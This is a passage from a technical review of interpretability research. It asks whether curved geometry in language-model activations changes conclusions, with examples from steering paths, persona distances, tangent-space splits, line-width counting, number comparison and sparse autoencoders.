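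| Task | Straying: straight line | Straying: fitted curve | Straying: learned metric | Target probability: both baselines | Target probability: learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

With equal freedom, the fitted curve loses its large advantage over the straight line. But neither baseline moved the model well. For weekdays, the target was the most likely token at the end of only 29% of paths, and along the way the most likely token was a day only about 4% or 5% of the time. Because both methods mostly failed, their near tie is little evidence about which route is better. Wurgaft and colleagues obtained smooth transitions with the same kind of partial replacement, so the difference in model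 or prompts may matter too.

The learned metric reached the target more reliably, but all three paths end at the same labelled average, so their shapes cannot explain the difference in target probability. The difference probably arises because replacing the whole activation has a stronger effect than replacing 64 components. Consistent with this, every encoder the team tested within the 64 components behaved almost exactly like the straight line.

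For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also report paths under the exact output metric, calculated through the last layers of the network, although they write elsewhere in the paper that they did not implement it. These paths differed from those of the learned encoder by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder may approximate the metric very well, or the paths may agree because the optimiser started from the straight line in both cases and moved neither path far from it.

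The learned metric strayed less than the baselines for the two shorter lists of answers and more for letters and ages. The team's explanation is that on long lists only the learned metric moves the model decisively, while the baselines mostly fail to steer and so stay close to the model's original output. But the baselines also failed to steer on weekdays, where they strayed far more than the learned metric. The team also leaves open whether the encoders were undertrained. Hellinger distance has a maximum of 1, which may also contribute. Any two predictions with no likely answers in common are about that far apart, so a long list gives the encoder little information about order. The paths are consistent with this, passing through 14% of the ages between the endpoints under the learned metric, compared with 95% along the fitted curve.

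Oozeer and colleagues say the missing control is to test both the straight line and the fitted curve with the whole activation replaced. Adding a path of straight segments between neighbouring averages would then show how much of any remaining advantage comes from the curve. In all the language tasks here, the answers have a known order or position and appear directly in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts still to test, for which no one has a ready-made order through which to draw a curve.

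## Whether geometry changes what interpretability studies conclude

Evidence that activations lie on a curved surface should change how researchers understand a network only if a flat account, which uses only straight directions, fails where a curved one succeeds. The two accounts must also have comparable freedom to fit the data. Claims about processing phases inferred from dimension, and most claims about steering along curves, have not yet met these conditions. Studies of personas, tangent spaces, numbers and sparse autoencoders come closer, because they either include a flat account or report enough detail to work out what one would have to explain. Curvature matters for one of two number tasks and for how to interpret sparse autoencoder features. The persona results and most of the tangent-space results have flat explanations that no one has ruled out.

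### A fair flat rival

A straight line is a special case of a curve, so the best curve always fits at least as well as the best line. A fair comparison therefore gives the flat model about as many adjustable parameters as the curved one. For example, a curve that spans six dimensions can be compared with a flat six-dimensional subspace. If researchers pick the layer where the curved method works best, they should also pick the best layer for the flat method.

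A flat description can also be accurate for curved data. Along the semicircle (cos t, sin t), the horizontal coordinate decreases as t grows, so this single direction orders all the points. Sarfati and colleagues make a similar point about classification, where parallel flat boundaries can separate three classes on a curved surface. A test of whether geometry matters therefore has to concern a particular prediction, such as which personas behave alike or how the output changes after an intervention.

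General comparisons of distances are too weak for this purpose. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026), a study of gene activity, compares Isomap distances between cells with straight-line distances. It finds a correlation above 0.9 for human sperm development and takes this as strong evidence that the data are approximately linear. But a perfect circle would also give a correlation above 0.9, because its arc and chord lengths correlate almost perfectly, as noted earlier.

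### Similarity between personas

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tested whether distances between activations predict which personas behave alike. They instructed three language models to adopt about 2,000 personas, roughly 1,500 of them synthetic and 500 literary characters. Each model answered 40 questions about everyday situations as each persona. They took the activation at the end of each answer, subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona, and averaged the differences to get one point per persona.

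They measured behaviour with 150 other questions, 48 of them multiple choice and the rest open-ended. From the answers they built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, a second persona that behaves similarly, and a third whose behaviour is at least three times as far from the anchor's. A distance between activations agrees with behaviour on a triplet if it also places the similar persona closer to the anchor. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

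| Distance between activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Graph with ordinary edge lengths | 63.8% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| Isomap | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Full method | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Mahalanobis distance divides the difference along each principal component by the standard deviation of the data in that direction. For example, suppose personas have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A persona that differs from the anchor by 5 along the first axis is farther away in Euclidean distance than one that differs by 2 along the second. After rescaling, the differences are 0.5 and 2, so the second persona is farther away. The rescaled space is still flat, and straight lines stay straight. Rescaling alone accounts for 2.2 of the 6.1 points that the full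 method gains on Llama, and for slightly more than 40% of the gain on the other two models.

The full method rescales separately around each persona. It finds the persona's nearest neighbours, keeps the d directions in which they vary most (about 22 for Llama), and calculates the variance λ along each direction. The squared length of a step is then the sum of

(step along direction a)² / λ_a

over these d directions. The method builds a neighbourhood graph with these lengths and finds the shortest paths through it.

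This local rescaling makes the distance depend on density. Suppose the personas lie on a flat sheet, about 1 apart on the left half and 0.1 apart on the right. The neighbourhoods on the right have a hundredth of the variance, so a step of the same size counts as ten times as long there. Because λ_a is the average squared step to the neighbours along direction a, the average squared length of a persona's edges is λ₁/λ₁ + λ₂/λ₂ + …, which equals the number of directions, d, apart from the effect of a small constant that the team adds to each λ. With 22 directions, a typical edge is about √22, or 4.7, long in dense and sparse regions alike.

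The full distance is therefore close to 4.7 times the number of hops, and minimising hops favours paths that go around dense regions. A path can therefore bend under this metric only because a flat sheet was sampled unevenly.

The paper's closest test of curvature alone is an ablation that removes the local rescaling from the method, leaving only shortest paths through a graph with ordinary edge lengths. Agreement on Llama then falls from 68.2% to 63.8%, which is 1.7 points above Euclidean distance but 0.5 points below flat Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance also does better than this graph on the other two models. The other 4.4 points of the full method's agreement depend on the local rescaling, which responds to both direction and density.

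Isomap complicates this comparison, because it also uses ordinary edge lengths but reaches 65.8%. The paper does not explain the difference. It may come from Isomap's final step, which places the points in a few dimensions and so discards some of the variation between them. Discarding variation could help whether or not the data are curved. The matching flat control would be straight-line distance after using principal component analysis to reduce the data to the same number of dimensions.

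Xu and colleagues argue that uneven sampling does not explain the curvature they measured. They sorted the personas into five groups by density and found that Ollivier–Ricci curvature still differed between professional and fictional personas within each group. The correlation between curvature and density was only 0.08. But the local rescaling already removes most of the effect of density on edge lengths, so the correlation should be low on flat data too. Personas matched for density can also still differ in clustering, which can produce both positive and negative graph curvature on a flat sheet.

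They also found that the full method's advantage on Llama is 1.4 points for the quarter of persona pairs with the lowest ratio of full to Euclidean distance and 11.7 points for the quarter with the highest. This is weaker evidence for curvature than it seems, because two distances that are nearly proportional rank triplets in nearly the same order. A distance that is better for any reason would therefore have to gain its advantage where the two diverge. The ratio also compares distances in different units, as the one in *Curveball Steering* does, so a ratio of 1 does not indicate a flat surface.

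The persona study therefore gives good reason to replace plain Euclidean distance, but not to conclude that personas lie on a curved surface. A stronger flat baseline would divide straight-line distances by the local spread around the two personas, without using a graph. The team also chose the layer by agreement with behaviour on 200 held-out personas, and a fair comparison would choose the layer separately for each distance.

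### Splitting an activation into straight and curved parts

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate straight from curved content within each activation. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions, h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂, with positive strengths a₁ and a₂. Changing either strength slightly gives another possible activation, so c₁ and c₂ both lie in the tangent space at h, and so does h. If the activations instead lie on a circle centered at the origin, the line from the origin to h is perpendicular to the circle's tangent at h.

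They therefore divide h into a tangent part, which is its projection onto the tangent space, and a normal part, which is the remainder. For example, suppose the surface is (cos t, sin t, s), where t is a curved feature and s a straight one. At t = 0 and s = 2, the activation is (1, 0, 2). The tangent directions are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the tangent part is (0, 0, 2) and the normal part is (1, 0, 0). The split puts the straight feature in the tangent part and the circle in the normal part.

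The split can misclassify features. If the circle's radius also varies, as it does for the weekdays, the tangent space includes the direction away from the origin, and the split counts the whole point as straight. In Olah's terms, the method detects whether a feature's vector can be scaled rather than whether the feature is one-dimensional. Conversely, a straight line that misses the origin has a normal part. Mackey and colleagues call the split a heuristic for this kind of reason.

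One test of the method used a small network that adds two numbers modulo 53 and also reproduces a list of eight numbers, at most two of which are nonzero. The network used two circles in a four-dimensional subspace for the addition and eight straight directions for the list. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced the addition to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved the addition but badly damaged the list. An account that uses only straight directions therefore fails here, although the test favoured the method because the circles were nearly perfect and the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart.

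This success depended on how the team estimated the tangent spaces. They got accurate estimates by taking the directions in which the inputs can vary and mapping them through the network's Jacobian. Estimates from principal component analysis on neighbouring activations were much noisier, because a point's neighbours often had different entries of the list switched on and so belonged to different flat pieces of the data. Most of the curvature and dimension methods in earlier sections also rely on neighbouring activations.

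For language models, Mackey and colleagues used a readout called the Jacobian lens, which approximates all the layers after a given one by their average Jacobian and ranks tokens by how strongly an activation promotes them. They tested whether each part of the activation placed an expected token near the top of the ranking, such as the missing link in a two-step factual question or a suitable rhyme. The table shows the average of the median ranks from six tests (lower is better).

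| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

The team concludes that most interpretable content lies in the tangent part. But one test, which looks for unstated concepts such as emotions, dominates these averages. On the other five tests, keeping only the tangent part still improves Qwen's average rank from 23 to 9, but worsens OLMo's from 9 to 14 and Llama's from 6 to 9.

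Intermediate results in arithmetic were the clearest exception. In OLMo, the median rank was 7 for the whole activation, 26 for the tangent part alone and 3 for the normal part alone. In Llama, removing either part made the rank worse. In Qwen, using only the tangent part improved the rank from 35 to 6, and the normal part was useless. These differences could reflect how the models represent numbers or how well the method estimated their tangent spaces. For OLMo, the tangent spaces estimated from neighbours and from the Jacobian hardly overlapped, and the one from neighbours contained about 98% of the activation's squared length, leaving only about 2% for the normal part.

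The results also depend on the choice of metric. When the team rescaled Llama's activations to give rarely used directions more weight, the normal part's average rank improved from 279 to 87, while the tangent part's worsened from 19 to 24. Moving the origin to the average activation made little difference to the tangent part.

A flat baseline for this experiment would project every activation onto one fixed subspace with as many dimensions as the tangent spaces. In Qwen, the tangent spaces have roughly 300 to 600 dimensions out of 3,584, far more than the few dozen that nearest-neighbour methods usually find. A fixed subspace of that size could also remove noise from the readout. The Jacobian lens is a single linear map for each layer, so it suits straight content better than curved content. Apart from OLMo's arithmetic, which points towards a curve, the language-model results are compatible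 with mostly straight representations, but these experiments were unlikely to detect curvature even if it was present.

### Counting characters in a line

A stronger case for curvature comes from how a model handles text with a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to track the number of characters in the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

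Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of its variance. Replacing an activation's coordinates in this six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. A linear probe also predicted the count from early activations with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the model stores the count along a single line.

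Two problems rule out representing the counts along a single line. First, keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable requires a large range of activation lengths. If 150 counts lie along a ray with neighbours 1 unit apart, the largest activation has to be about 150 times as long as the smallest, whereas on a circle with the same spacing, every activation has a length of about 24. Second, transformers repeatedly normalise the length of their activations, which would squeeze the outer points of a ray together.

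The other problem is how attention compares two quantities. An attention head applies a linear map to each and takes the dot product. If the count i and the line width k each lie along one line, the score is essentially their product, i × k. With 40 characters written, a line width of 45 scores 1,800 and a line width of 100 scores 4,000, so the head responds more strongly when the end of the line is farther away. If both quantities lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, the head can rotate one of them to produce a score of

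cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

This is 1 when five characters remain and −0.34 when 60 remain. A rotation needs at least two dimensions.

The weights of the model's attention heads fit this explanation. Before the relevant head applied its linear maps, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, a count had a similarity of nearly 1 with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone cannot distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

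In the last step, the network represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Geometry changes the conclusion here because a researcher who stopped at the linear probe would have the wrong mechanism for comparing counts with widths. A one-dimensional account of the comparison fails. A flat model with a separate direction for each of the 150 counts could also match counts to widths, but it would need far more dimensions than the six the network uses. The team knew the count at every token, so they could find the curve with averages and principal components, without a neighbourhood graph or a curvature estimator.

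The mechanism may not apply to all ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three smaller models. They found one-dimensional curves when the model could compute the quantity from nearby tokens. When it had to gather information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning, the representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent.

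### Comparing two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers form a curve, but the curve seems unnecessary for this task. The team searched instead for a single direction that controls the answer.

For example, they ran the model on the pair 60 and 10, and again on the pair 3 and 10. In the second run, they took the activation at the first number and replaced only its coordinate along the chosen direction with the value from the first run. If the model uses this coordinate to compare the numbers, it should treat the first number as the larger and answer 3. On held-out examples, the answer changed as predicted 94% of the time. The coordinate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number, so numbers are unevenly spaced along a straight direction.

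An attention head then copies the first number to the second number's position, where it is represented along a direction almost perpendicular to the second number's. Their sum lies in a plane where a straight line separates "first is larger" from "second is larger". Changing the two coordinates in this plane affected the answer about as much as replacing the entire activation at that point. Twelve neurons in the next steps do much of the comparison, first within limited ranges of numbers and then across all of them. With three numbers, the model again adds up one straight direction per number.

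The counting model also adds two quantities in perpendicular directions for its final decision, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Comparing sizes requires only a boundary, which a line through the activations can provide. Detecting that a count is just below a width requires a score that rises and then falls, which an attention head cannot produce if the count and the width are each represented along a single line.

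The tasks also differ in precision. The interventions on Qwen used pairs of numbers that had different first digits and were more than 10 apart, whereas the counting model has to distinguish neighbouring counts. The single direction may therefore be too coarse to decide between 36 and 38, even though Qwen compares them correctly. Hindupur and colleagues also note that they showed that the direction is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is necessary, so other parts of the activation may support the same comparison.

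Those other parts do carry information. When the team replaced the whole activation at the second number, the model sometimes mixed the digits of two numbers. In one example, the original run contained 70 and the altered run contained 33, and the model answered 30. Changing only the comparison direction mostly avoids this, which suggests that the number's size and its digits are partly separate. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) examines what the rest of the curve does and warns against assuming that a computation relies on all the geometry researchers can see.

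For this comparison task, the flat account passes the test, and the curve doesn't change the explanation. Plots of the activations show a curve whether or not it affects the explanation, so a study of any other concept would have to intervene on the model to find out which is the case.

### Features that share a curve

Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find the circle of weekdays, can reconstruct curved data well, but their dictionary vectors are hard to interpret one at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. It can capture the curve with a small, fixed group of vectors that span the subspace containing it, or tile the curve with vectors that are each active only along a short stretch.

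Four vectors, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes, are enough to capture a circle. With tiling, the number of vectors depends on the accuracy required. If only one of n evenly spaced vectors is active at a time, the largest error is sin(π/n) times the radius, which is 0.38 of the radius for eight vectors and 0.20 for 16. Letting two neighbouring vectors be active together removes the error, but each vector still describes only part of the circle.

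In the counting curve, for example, ten features tile the counts from 1 to 150. Two or three are active at a time, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely. Mackey and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on their small addition network and found that 22 of its 28 features tiled the two circles, while the other six served the straight part of the task. The number of features is therefore much larger than the number of separate quantities in these networks.

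Bhalla and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an ideal decoder will find a compact group. If the curve lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k dictionary vectors, the cosine similarity between any two vectors in the whole dictionary must be below 1 / (2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for the six-dimensional counting curve. Features that tile neighbouring stretches of a curve break the condition because they point in similar directions.

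The team mixed known curves and surfaces in a 128-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 512 vectors on the mixtures. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when about four vectors were active at a time. With fewer, it split each shape across unrelated groups. With more, many redundant vectors became active for each point and individual vectors lost their specific meaning, which the team calls "dilution". The team reports a similar mixture of partial capture and partial tiling in a language model. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the features represent the underlying shape coherently.

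The team could recover the shapes afterwards from which features were active together and which excluded each other. They fitted an Ising model, a model from physics that assigns a positive or negative coupling to each pair of features. On the synthetic data, groups of strongly coupled features matched the original shapes. Similar direction alone does not reliably show which features belong together. Two features on opposite sides of a circle belong to the same shape, but they point in opposite directions and are never active together.

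Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several known problems with sparse autoencoders. Different training runs may find different features because many tilings of one curve are equally good. Steering with one feature may work poorly because it pushes activations along a single local direction and off the curve. Labels for individual features may mislead if the features make sense only as a group. These explanations are plausible, but all three problems could also have other causes, such as poor training.

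A flat dictionary is adequate for reconstructing activations, since straight vectors can approximate a curve to any desired accuracy, but it gives a wrong inventory of concepts when researchers treat each vector as a separate concept. This case has the widest consequences of the four for everyday interpretability work, because researchers routinely count, label and steer with single features.

### Autoencoder error across layers

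Curvature may also affect how large a dictionary needs to be. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 published sparse autoencoders for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Earlier work had found that the reconstruction error L at one layer of a GPT-4 model follows the law

L = A · n^(−α) + B

where n is the number of dictionary vectors. The exponent α sets how quickly larger dictionaries reduce the error, and B is a floor that no dictionary can get below at a given number of active vectors. The team estimated α at every layer and tested whether the geometry of the activations predicts it.

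A rough calculation shows why dimension and curvature should have different effects. If a surface has a radius of curvature R, a flat patch that extends a distance h from the point of contact misses the surface by about h² / 2R at its edge. Covering a d-dimensional surface with n patches makes h proportional to n^(−1/d), so the squared error is proportional to

n^(−4/d) / R²

Doubling the number of patches reduces the squared error by 75% in two dimensions but by only 13% in 20 dimensions. Stronger curvature increases the error but doesn't change these percentages.

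Zaher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds and varied dimension and curvature independently. Dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. This is good evidence that curvature can limit a sparse autoencoder, because the team knew the manifolds' true shapes.

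The evidence from Gemma is less direct. Geometric measurements predicted α at layers left out of the fit, which network depth alone could not do reliably. But these measurements were dimension estimates from TwoNN and curvature estimates from the residuals and rotation of tangent spaces estimated from neighbours, and both kinds are hard to trust for the reasons given in earlier sections. Most layers also had autoencoders of only two shared sizes, which is too few to separate α from the floor B. The comparison across layers covers only 26 layers in one model and 42 in the other, even though there are 844 autoencoders.

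Depth is also a weak alternative explanation to compare with geometry. A flat cloud of points is also harder to describe with a few vectors when it spreads over more directions, and Schulte and Rügamer found that this spread rises and falls with estimated dimension. Sparse autoencoders miss something when data are curved, but how much of their error in Gemma comes from curvature is still unknown. A direct test would add the spread of variance across principal components as a competing predictor of α.
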